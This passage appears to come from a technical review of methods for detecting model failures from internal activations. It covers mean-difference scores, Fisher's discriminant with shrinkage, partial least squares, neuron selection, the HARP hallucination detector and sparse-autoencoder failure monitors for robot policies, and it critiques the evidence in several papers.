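Let m₁ be the mean activation of the training failures and m₀ that of the successes. The method scores each new activation x along the estimated class shift, measured from the midpoint between the two means:

w = m₁ − m₀

s(x) = (x − ½(m₁ + m₀))·w / ‖w‖

The score s(x) is positive exactly when x is closer to the failure mean m₁ than to the success mean m₀, because ‖x − m₀‖² − ‖x − m₁‖² = 2‖w‖s(x). Scoring along the class shift is therefore the same as comparing distances to the two class means. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use this score with the sign reversed, so that high values mean success.

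The number of labels this method needs depends mostly on the rarer class. The method tolerates random labelling mistakes fairly well. If the classes are equally large and a share η of the labels in each is wrong, the expected class shift keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2η of its length. At η = 0.2 the length falls to 60%, so a team needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

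The method does not correct for structural noise that several coordinates share. It also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.469 on GPT-2's original activations, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.719 after standardising each coordinate. On the four other models they tested both ways, standardising added less than 0.02 to the AUROC.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

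Fisher's discriminant, the formula behind the error correctors described earlier, adjusts the class shift for shared noise. It uses the within-class covariance C, which the engineer computes after subtracting from each activation the mean m(yᵢ) of its own class:

C = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m(yᵢ))(xᵢ − m(yᵢ))ᵀ

w = C⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

In the earlier two-coordinate example, multiplying the class shift (2, 0) by C⁻¹ gives (8.02, −8), which is almost exactly the direction of x₁ − x₂, and raises accuracy from 54% to 98%.

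Inverting C means dividing by the variance along each of its eigenvectors. The n deviations from the class means span at most n − 2 directions. With 100 labelled runs at a width of 4,096, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,998 directions, so C has no inverse. Fan and Fan point out that the rule cannot be applied when d exceeds n.

A pseudo-inverse avoids dividing by zero by ignoring the directions with zero variance, but it also discards most of the class shift. In the earlier model with equal noise in every direction, the mean difference was 68% accurate with 200 examples at full width. Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse would reach only about 54%, because the 198 directions it keeps contain on average 5% of the shift's squared length. Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that this rule's error rate tends to one half as d/n grows. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in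 High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) starts from this result.

The estimated covariance can still be inaccurate when there are more runs than dimensions. With 8,192 runs at a width of 4,096 and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances along its principal directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9. For normal data with equal noise in all directions, a standard result is that using this estimate reduces the separation between the classes to √(1 − d/n) of what the plain mean difference gives, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of runs. This factor is 0.71 when n is twice d and 0.95 when n is ten times d, which at this width takes about 41,000 labelled runs.

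The usual remedy is to shrink the covariance towards a simple one:

C_ρ = (1 − ρ)C + ρvI

Here v is the average variance of the coordinates and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least ρv, so the inverse exists. scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* recommends shrinkage when training samples are few compared with features. At ρ = 0 the method is Fisher's original rule, and at ρ = 1 it is the difference of class means. With unlimited data, the two-coordinate example gives:

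| Shrinkage ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 81% | 58% | 54% |

Shrinkage only hurts here because the covariance is known exactly. With few examples, it helps for the same reason as a ridge penalty.

Ridge regression on 0/1 labels, with a matching α, gives exactly the same direction as the shrunken discriminant, so tuning ρ is much the same as tuning the L2 penalty. The covariance of all runs, failures included, also leads to the same direction as the within-class covariance. A team can therefore estimate the covariance from thousands of unlabelled runs with a similar failure rate and use the labelled runs only to estimate the class shift.

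Another way to get an invertible covariance is to apply PCA first. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, kept 128 principal components and fitted a discriminant on up to 300 passages per class. Their classes were eight kinds of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and not errors. On Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.937 with the discriminant and 0.938 with class means alone after PCA. On Gemma4-31B, the discriminant did better than class means, with 0.899 against 0.872.

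The independence rule is a cruder alternative that ignores correlations. It keeps only the diagonal of C, dividing each coordinate's mean difference by that coordinate's variance. Bickel and Levina found that it beats Fisher's rule when d far exceeds n, but *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that their argument relies on the pseudo-inverse and does not apply to invertible covariance estimates. Ignoring correlations can also raise the error rate substantially. In one theoretical example in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), the independence rule has an error rate of 30.9%, compared with 6.7% for Fisher's rule.

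### Partial least squares

PLS adjusts the class shift in steps, without inverting a covariance matrix. *New developments in Sparse PLS regression* (Magnanensi, Maumy-Bertrand and colleagues, 2016) gives the procedure for a single label. The centred activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the centred 0/1 labels form a vector y.

1. Compute the covariance of every coordinate with the label and scale the result to length 1: w₁ = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.
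2. Score every example along this direction: t₁ = Xw₁.
3. Predict each coordinate from t₁ with a one-variable regression and keep the residuals: X₁ = X − t₁p₁ᵀ, where p₁ = Xᵀt₁ / (t₁·t₁). Do the same for the label: y₁ = y − c₁t₁, where c₁ = (y·t₁) / (t₁·t₁).
4. Find the second direction by repeating step 1 on the residuals: w₂ = X₁ᵀy₁ / ‖X₁ᵀy₁‖.
5. Continue until there are k directions, then fit a logistic regression to the k scores.

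The first direction is exactly the class shift, since Xᵀy = (n₁n₀/n)(m₁ − m₀) for n₁ failures and n₀ successes. The second direction corrects errors left by the first. In the two-coordinate example, t₁ is x₁, and predicting x₂ from x₁ leaves the residual x₂ − 0.99x₁, which is about e − 0.99y. Although x₂ contains no information about failure by itself, this residual tracks failure closely because the regression has removed the topic that both coordinates shared. Accuracy in this example is 54% with one PLS component and 98% with two.

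Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, show that when the classes are equal in size, using one component classifies the same way as distance to the class means, and using all the nonzero components gives linear discriminant analysis. Like ρ, the number of components therefore sets how far the detector moves from the mean difference towards Fisher's rule.

Every additional component needs more labels, because its direction comes from residuals in which less signal remains. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) shows that PLS, like the linear probes discussed earlier, perfectly separates randomly labelled points when there are at least twice as many features as samples. If we add enough components, the later ones will also fit wrong labels. Magnanensi and colleagues cite a proof by Chun and Keleş that PLS estimates do not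 converge on the true values when n is far smaller than d. Many PLS users therefore select coordinates first.

Labels don't always help. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues found that PLS identified ten informative features better than PCA did when those features formed two well-defined clusters. When the label instead depended on whether the features' sum passed a threshold, PCA did better, but only because the informative features were correlated with one another and the other features were not.

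### Selecting coordinates and neurons

Selection keeps some of the original numbers and drops the rest. A common filter, which Magnanensi and colleagues describe, gives coordinate j the ratio of its variation between classes to its variation within them:

Rⱼ = Σ_c n_c(m_cj − mⱼ)² / Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − m(yᵢ)ⱼ)²

The class c is either failure or success, n_c is the number of examples in class c, and m_cj is the mean of coordinate j in that class. The engineer keeps the coordinates with the highest ratios, but there is no agreed rule for how many to keep.

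The number of labels the filter needs depends on how concentrated the class shift is. With 20 failures and 80 successes, the best of 4,096 independent, uninformative coordinates would differ between the classes by about 0.9 standard deviations by chance, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.74. If a class shift of length 3 were split evenly among five coordinates, it would move each by 1.3 standard deviations, and the filter would find most of them. If the same shift were spread evenly over all 4,096, it would move each by only 0.05, and the filter would pick almost entirely by chance. The selection must use only the training folds, like every other fitted step.

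Selecting individual dimensions makes more sense inside an MLP, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, than in the residual stream, whose axes have no special status. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, compared correct and incorrect solutions that a model wrote to the same problem. They averaged each neuron over all the tokens of a solution, kept neurons whose average was positive for one outcome and negative for the other, and ranked them by the difference between the two averages. The sign rule is an odd test of usefulness, because it keeps a neuron that averages 0.01 and −0.01 but drops one that averages 5 and 3. The ranking also ignores how much each neuron varies among correct solutions or among incorrect ones.

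Dong and colleagues mainly used the neurons to steer the model, by adding to their activations during generation. On the AIME-24 competition problems, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 47.8% to 60.9%. Steering neurons chosen by a probe's weights lowered it to 43.5%, which they take as evidence that probe weights are an unstable guide. But these percentages match 11, 14 and 10 correct answers out of 23, so the results differ by only a few problems, and on AMC-12, another problem set, the neurons chosen by probe weights did better. For detection, they selected activations from the prompt with a filter of the kind described above and reached an AUROC of 0.835 on AIME problems. A probe on the last token scored 0.764, but it also used a different classifier.

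*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives a better theoretical reason to distrust individual weights. It proves that for ridge regression, no pattern of correlations makes it easy both to predict well and to recover the true weights. A useful detector's weights may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons matter. Correlated coordinates also make the choice of neurons arbitrary. In a simulation by Magnanensi and colleagues with 1,000 predictors in groups of near-copies, two predictors from different groups did as well as all 1,000.

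Sparse PLS selects coordinates by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each direction, which sets many weights to zero. According to *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression* (2023), the error bounds improve considerably when the first direction involves few coordinates, but it is doubtful that this condition holds for a residual stream.

### The dimension sweep in *The Confidence Manifold*

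Cho and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these methods on language models. They gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the paired right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA and recorded the activation at the last token. They standardised the activations, projected them with PLS and fitted a logistic regression, using only the training folds for each step. All answers to a question stayed in the same fold.

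| AUROC by number of PLS dimensions | 1 | Best | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (at 3) | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (at 3) | 0.830 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (at 5) | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (at 5) | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (at 2) | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (at 2) | 0.943 | 0.939 |

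Every model's AUROC peaked at between 2 and 8 dimensions and then declined. For two models, the researchers also chose the number of dimensions within the training data. This gave an AUROC of 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large, close to the figures in the main sweep, so the peak was not simply the result of choosing the best number afterwards. On three other question sets, Qwen2-7B peaked at 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. The choice of layer affected AUROC much more than the number of dimensions did. In one model, AUROC at five dimensions rose from 0.52 at the worst layer to 0.92 at the best, while AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.86 with one dimension to 0.92 with five.

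Within eight PLS dimensions, comparing distances to the two class means worked about as well as a trained probe, with AUROCs within about 0.02 of each other on all nine models. Giving each class its own covariance raised AUROC by 0.01 on Qwen2-7B, and splitting each class into two clusters lowered it by 0.024. These results suggest that the activations for right and wrong answers differ mainly in their means. PLS is biased towards that conclusion, because it selects directions in which the means differ and can miss classes that differ only in spread. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured distances to class means in the full space, after standardising. The AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across nine models, so the signal was present before projection, and PLS raised them by 0.03 to 0.08.

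They also varied the number of labels, refitting PLS each time. On Qwen2-7B, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and eight PLS dimensions, the results were:

| Labelled answers | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.638 | 0.780 | 0.827 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression | 0.636 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.894 |

A team with 20 failures and 80 successes has an effective sample of 64, so it might expect a score of about 0.84 on data this favourable. GPT-2 did worse, scoring 0.69 with 25 labels. Cho and colleagues describe this as about 90% of its full-data score, but guessing scores 0.5, which is already about 65% of the full-data score. The 25 labels achieved about 70% of the full-data improvement over guessing.

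### Whether the fall shows a low-dimensional signal

Cho and colleagues conclude from the sweep that the correctness signal occupies 2 to 8 dimensions and that further dimensions add noise. The second claim is better supported than the first, because any linear detector for two classes scores along one direction, however many components were used to find that direction. The number of PLS components is the number of times the method has corrected the class shift, and the best number depends on how many corrections the labels can support.

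A signal that lies in a single direction would produce a similar fall. Suppose the noise is equal everywhere, as in the earlier model, with GPT-2's width of 768 and 1,024 training examples, which is about the largest training set in any fold according to the paper's sample counts. If the mean difference scores an AUROC of 0.72, using all the PLS components would multiply the separation by √(1 − 768/1,024) = 0.5 and lower the AUROC to 0.61. GPT-2's measured AUROC was 0.718 with one component and 0.621 with 32. The equal-noise model does not explain the rise between one and three components, which probably comes from cancelling correlated noise, as in the two-coordinate example.

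This account also predicts a smaller fall when a network's width far exceeds the size of its training set. The fall from the peak was 0.137 for GPT-2, 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B with a width of 4,096, and 0.012 for Qwen2.5-14B with a width of 5,120. The wider models also have a stronger signal, so width alone may not explain the difference. A better test would repeat the sweep with different numbers of labels. If the peak moved to more components as labels increased, its position would depend on the number of labels as well as the signal. The paper's label-budget experiments fixed the number of components at five or eight.

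Two other results in the paper are evidence against the idea that extra dimensions are harmful in themselves. One comes from a full-width logistic regression with an L2 penalty, and the other from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to look for k directions such that swapping a right answer's coordinates along them with a wrong answer's flips a classifier's prediction.

| AUROC | PLS, best | PLS, 32 | DAS, best | DAS, 32 | Full width with penalty |
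|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.758 | 0.621 | 0.762 | 0.735 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.896 | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.894 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.927 | 0.906 | 0.92 |

At 32 dimensions, GPT-2 lost 0.137 with PLS but only 0.027 with DAS. The penalised probe, which used all the dimensions, beat the best PLS result for each of these models. That advantage did not hold in a separate comparison on GPT-2, where a linear probe scored 0.754 and class means in eight PLS dimensions scored 0.777.

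Léger and Chatelain (2025) prove in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* that PLS between two high-dimensional datasets can pick out directions that the datasets do not share, and can split one shared component into two, which makes the shared signal look higher-dimensional than it is. Their theory excludes the case of a single label, so it gives a reason to interpret PLS dimensions cautiously here but does not prove that the same errors occur.

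If a team has few labelled failures, these results support starting with the standardised mean difference, trying two or three PLS components, and comparing both with a penalised full-width probe. The team can then use cross-validation to choose among the three without determining how many dimensions the signal has.

### What the causal tests measure

Cho and colleagues base their claim about causal dimension on DAS alone. Its AUROC peaked at one to five dimensions in the five models they tested. But they ran DAS on stored activations to flip a classifier's prediction, so the test shows how few directions a detector needs, not how many the language model uses to produce an answer. AUROC also varied little with dimension. GPT-2 scored 0.751 with one dimension and 0.762 with five.

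Steering tests the language model itself. The researchers added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations as it answered 617 held-out questions. Its error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards wrong answers and 52% with the strongest push towards right ones. Random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one point. Five other models showed the same pattern, with effects of 2.8 to 10.0 points. The researchers judged whether answers were correct by counting the words they shared with reference answers. This measure is rough, but they also used it for the controls. Steering shows that one direction matters, but not how many others do, as Cho and colleagues say.

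Erasure methods give conflicting estimates of the signal's dimension. As reported earlier, removing one direction, chosen to eliminate the signal, reduced the probes to guessing. Yet iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly removes a probe's weight direction, left AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds. A signal confined to eight dimensions should have disappeared long before then. Each round probably removes only some of the class shift, as in the two-coordinate example. If so, the number of rounds measures dimension no better than the number of PLS components does.

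### Intrinsic and discriminative dimension

Cho and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which does not depend on the labels, from each activation's distances T₁ to T_k to its k nearest neighbours:

D = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ log(T_k / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j from 1 to k − 1

The formula works because the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power D. In high dimensions, most neighbours lie almost as far away as the k-th, so the logarithms in the formula are small and the estimate of D is large. The estimates fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 in the layers where probes worked best.

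Discriminative dimension is the number of directions in which successes and failures differ, which the paper gives as 2 to 8. Discriminative and intrinsic dimension do not determine each other. A cloud of activations could vary in 500 directions while failures differed from successes in only one. The intrinsic dimension also need not match the number of coordinates a linear probe requires, because a curved cloud can have few local directions and still extend through many dimensions, just as a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two coordinates.

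In the paper's data, intrinsic dimension explained only 18% of the variation in AUROC. It was also nearly useless for detecting errors, since scoring each answer by the intrinsic dimension around it gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for class means in eight PLS dimensions.

Earlier work had found that models represent truth in few dimensions. Marks and Tegmark showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that the mean difference matches or beats trained linear probes on true and false statements. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters share a small truth subspace, with additional structure for negated statements. Negation is a clearer reason to use a second dimension than a peak in a PLS sweep. If a direction that marks truth in "Paris is in France" reverses for sentences containing "not", a detector must also distinguish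 negated sentences from affirmative ones.

### Supplied answers and written ones

All the AUROCs in the sweep come from answers the researchers supplied. To measure the difference this makes, they had Qwen2-7B answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where a program can grade the chosen letter exactly. Class means in five PLS dimensions scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers but 0.688 on 199 answers the model chose itself. The researchers reported no figure for free-form answers because their two automatic judges disagreed too often. By contrast, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took their labels from answers the models wrote themselves, so their figure of 160 examples is a better guide to how many labels are needed in practice.

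The advantage of activations over the model's own stated judgment was also specific to TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to produce confident mistakes. Cho and colleagues scored answers by the probability that Qwen2-7B would say "Yes" when asked if they were correct. On TruthfulQA, this method had an AUROC of 0.477, compared with 0.929 for class means. On three ordinary question sets, it scored between 0.925 and 0.952, within about 0.03 of the activation-based detector, and it required no labelled failures.

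## Using the model's output weights or sparse features

Principal components and PLS directions contain sampling noise because they are computed from recorded activations. A model's weights don't have this noise, and HARP, a detector of false answers, takes its directions from the weights that turn the last activation into scores for the next token. A sparse autoencoder also learns from activations, but they don't need labels, so a team can record millions of them. It replaces each activation with a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.

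### How HARP chooses its directions

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation h by the unembedding matrix W, which has d columns and a row for every vocabulary item. This gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the uᵢ are perpendicular patterns of token scores. The singular value σᵢ measures how much W scales activations along vᵢ. If aᵢ is the component of h along vᵢ, this component adds σᵢaᵢuᵢ to the token scores. A direction with a tiny singular value therefore has little effect on the next token, unless aᵢ is very large.

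Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, keep these low-impact directions and discard the rest. They argue that the final activation contains intermediate results that the model does not express in the next word, and that these lie where W barely responds. They call the kept directions the reasoning subspace. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the decomposition of W, once per model.
2. Keep the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values.
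3. Project each token's final activation onto them.
4. Give each token a score between 0 and 1 with a small neural network.
5. Take the highest token score as the score of the whole answer.

Each label applies to a whole answer, so training compares only the answer's highest token score with the label. In one example, "Shanghai" scored 0.73 in the answer "The capital of the United States is Shanghai!", while every token of the correct answer scored below 0.01.

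Because the directions come from the weights, a team needs its labels only to find the class shift within them. In the earlier model with equal noise in all directions, 20 labeled failures and 80 labeled successes give an AUROC of 0.65 at a width of 4,096. Projecting onto 256 directions would raise the AUROC to 0.90 if they contained the whole class shift, but lower it to 0.54 if they contained only as much of the shift as 256 random directions do. The projection gives the same AUROC as the full width when the 256 directions hold about a quarter of the shift's squared length.

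### HARP's results and ablations

Hu and colleagues tested HARP on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B with four question sets. The models received only the question in NQ Open, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, but in TyDiQA they also received a passage containing the answer. Hu and colleagues compared HARP with six other methods, including HaloScope and semantic entropy.

| AUROC | NQ Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
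|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HARP | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.928 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, best other method | 0.789 | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.748 |
| LLaMA, HARP | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.866 |
| LLaMA, best other method | 0.627 | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.824 |

The comparison gives HARP an advantage because HARP trains on labelled answers, ten for each training question. The other methods use no labels, apart from the few that HaloScope needs to choose its settings, so part of the gap comes from the labels. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same labelled answers would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the projection.

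The test set also makes high scores easier to reach. Hu and colleagues called a question known if at least one of the model's sampled answers matched the reference. They trained on 75% of the known questions, then tested on the other 25% and on every unknown question. Nearly all answers to unknown questions are wrong, so a detector can do well by recognising hard questions. For example, a test might have 100 known questions, with 80 answered correctly and 20 wrongly, and 60 unknown questions, all answered wrongly. A detector that only separated known from unknown questions would have an AUROC of 0.875.

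Two ablations replaced the projection with other ways of getting the same number of features. One used the final activation without projecting it, and the other projected it onto randomly chosen vᵢ.

| AUROC | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, NQ Open | LLaMA, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection, same size | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |
| Random directions | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
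| HARP | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

These large differences suggest that the directions W responds to least carry far more information about errors than an equal number of others. But both alternatives also discard about 95% of the activation, so the ablations don't show that a detector gains anything by dropping the other directions. Showing that would require a comparison with a penalised probe on the full width. Such probes matched or beat PCA in the studies that tuned the penalty.

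Hu and colleagues also tried subspaces of 32 to 1,024 directions and found that 256 worked best. That is 7% of Qwen's width of 3,584 and 6% of LLaMA's 4,096, slightly more than the 5% in the method's description. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they may have used the test answers to choose the size.

### Whether the kept directions hold reasoning

HARP's theory defines the reasoning subspace as the directions whose singular values are exactly zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that singular values in real models are rarely zero. The last 5% are only much smaller than the others, so the boundary between "semantic" and "reasoning" directions is a choice. To check that the choice was reasonable, they removed the components along the last 5% of directions from the final activation and recomputed the token scores. The model's original tokens still ranked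 highest. This shows that these directions have little influence on which token scores highest, but it doesn't show what information they contain.

HARP may be detecting the model's confidence. Both models rescale the activation to a fixed length just before the unembedding matrix, so a larger component in the kept directions leaves less for the others and shrinks the differences between token scores. If the kept directions' share of the squared length rose from 5% to 50%, those differences would shrink by about 27%, ignoring the learned weights in the rescaling step. A top token that had been 55 times as likely as the runner-up would become 18 times as likely. But confidence is probably not the whole explanation. On TyDiQA with Qwen, the perplexity of the model's own answer had an AUROC of 0.305. Reversing its sign would give 0.695, still well below HARP's 0.884.

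Hu and colleagues also found that late layers have a larger component in the kept directions than early layers do. However, they represented each layer by its single dominant direction, without first subtracting the mean. That direction mostly reflects the offset that all activations share, so we can learn little from it about how the model handles a particular question. In another test, they asked a model for the capital of an invented place called Epsilon. The model named a made-up city, but after they removed eight of the directions at the first layer, it replied only that the capital was probably the seat of government. The test used one question, and the paper describes no control that removed other directions.

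The four question sets contain mostly factual questions, so they are a poor test of reasoning. Arithmetic problems would be better because researchers could check whether a probe recovers the intermediate results more accurately from these directions than from others. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to describe HARP's subspace as the part of the activation that least affects the next token.

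### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions uᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

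x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)uᵢ

Training uses no labels. It minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this rule to OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters. Their autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, and they chose λ so that about 50 were active at a time. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, applied a rule called TopK to the same policy, which keeps the 64 largest of 2,048 feature strengths and sets the rest to zero.

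An activation can represent more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, giving 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If all three features are active with a strength of 2, they cancel to (0, 0), and the encoder outputs zero for each. Many researchers believe that networks use roughly this method, called superposition, to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

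A probe on sparse features is easier to fit if failures affect only a few of them, even though a probe on all 16,384 features has four times as many weights as one on the original 4,096 activations. A class shift spread over thousands of coordinates in the residual stream might fall on one or two features, and a detector that uses only those has one or two weights to fit.

Finding those features still requires labels. Suppose each of the 16,384 features is active in five of 100 runs, for reasons unrelated to failure. If 20 of the runs failed, the chance that a given feature's five runs are all failures is about 1 in 4,900. Around three features would be active only in failures by coincidence, and a team could easily mistake them for error signals.

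The reconstruction is also imperfect. On one set of tasks, Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder left 20% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations unexplained, and 22% when the robot started from unfamiliar positions. Minimizing squared error favors the directions that vary most, so the autoencoder can lose a weak error signal for the same reason PCA can.

Structural noise is a problem here too. Ahmed and colleagues left out two tokens whose activations were far longer than the rest. In a policy running on a physical robot, an offset shared by all activations made up 88% to 95% of their length. The researchers had to subtract the mean before any value of λ gave about 50 active features.

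### Robot features that peak during failures

Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and 48% of the runs failed. They averaged each feature's strength over a rolling window of 40 steps and recorded the highest average in each run. Of the 30 runs with the highest values for feature 480, 29 failed. These 30 runs came from four of the ten tasks. The feature typically became strong when the arm stayed almost still beside the object it was supposed to move.

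Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30, but each feature's top 30 came entirely from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the policy fails 88% of the time. A feature that responded to moka pots and had nothing to do with failure would average about 26 failures in its top 30 and have a 3% chance of at least 29. If the autoencoder has a few dozen features specific to this task, one or two would reach 29 by chance. Feature 480 is better evidence because it covers several tasks, although its count should also be compared with the failure rates of those tasks.

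Two other choices probably inflate the counts. Rogers and colleagues picked the features with the most extreme counts, so new runs would probably give less extreme ones. Failed runs also lasted the full 520 steps, while successful runs ended sooner, so failed runs had more chances to reach a high value.

They then trained logistic regressions to predict the outcome from the features. On 95 held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.81 with sparse features and 0.80 with the original activations. Much of this may come from recognising the task, because success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across tasks. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of 0.70. The predictor scored 0.68 during the first 80 steps, so it may have been doing little more than recognising the task early on.

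A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues estimated when each failing run could no longer recover by letting the policy try again four times from each saved simulator state. Before that point, sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 and the original activations 0.65, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. With a strict alarm threshold, the sparse-feature detector warned in time of 33% of failures and raised false alarms in 14% of successes. With a looser threshold, it warned in time of 88% of failures but raised false alarms in 64% of successes.

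### Named features as a robot monitor

Ahmed and colleagues used only features they could name by a fixed rule. They started with a list of facts about the robot, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a fact if the fact was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and if the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the fact was true. They then tested whether the name still met these thresholds in episodes they had not used to choose it.

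Their detector records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on and off. A logistic model combines these numbers into a score. From each failed episode, the researchers trained only on the frames after it had started to go wrong, so the detector did not learn to treat its faultless early part as a failure. They compared it with a dense detector, which used the full activation and its running averages.

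| Policy and tasks | Dense AUROC | Named-feature AUROC | Dense false alarms | Named-feature false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| π0.5, four tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
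| π0.5 on a physical robot, stove | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5 on a physical robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

Named features therefore detected failures about as well as full activations did. In the simulated tests of π0.5, they caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for full activations, and typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. Scores on the physical robot were much lower, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so few frames showed the failure.

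On OpenVLA, a variant that used the highest of three scores raised 7% to 21% of its alarms before the failure had begun, compared with 29% to 38% for the dense detector on the Spatial and Object tasks. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as evidence that named features respond to the failure itself rather than to earlier differences between episodes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dense detector had no combined variant. A premature alarm might also be a correct early warning, since the researchers date the start of a failure partly by when successful runs normally reach the next stage of the task.

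Removing the running averages and switching rates lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on the Object and Goal tasks. Switching from full activations to sparse features changed it by at most 0.02 on the same tasks, so adding a short history to a detector may help more.

Named features are useful mainly because they show an engineer what triggered an alarm. If "the gripper closes next" is active while "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early. The names also have some causal support. Holding one feature strongly active made OpenVLA's arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motions, up from at most 25%. But the written explanations identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule.

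Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work that found most features in robot policies are memorised, meaning they respond to a few particular scenes. They attribute this to averaging all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. Their own autoencoder reads each token separately. Rogers and colleagues averaged over the image tokens, which might explain why three of their four strongest failure features worked on only one task.

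### Evidence against sparse features

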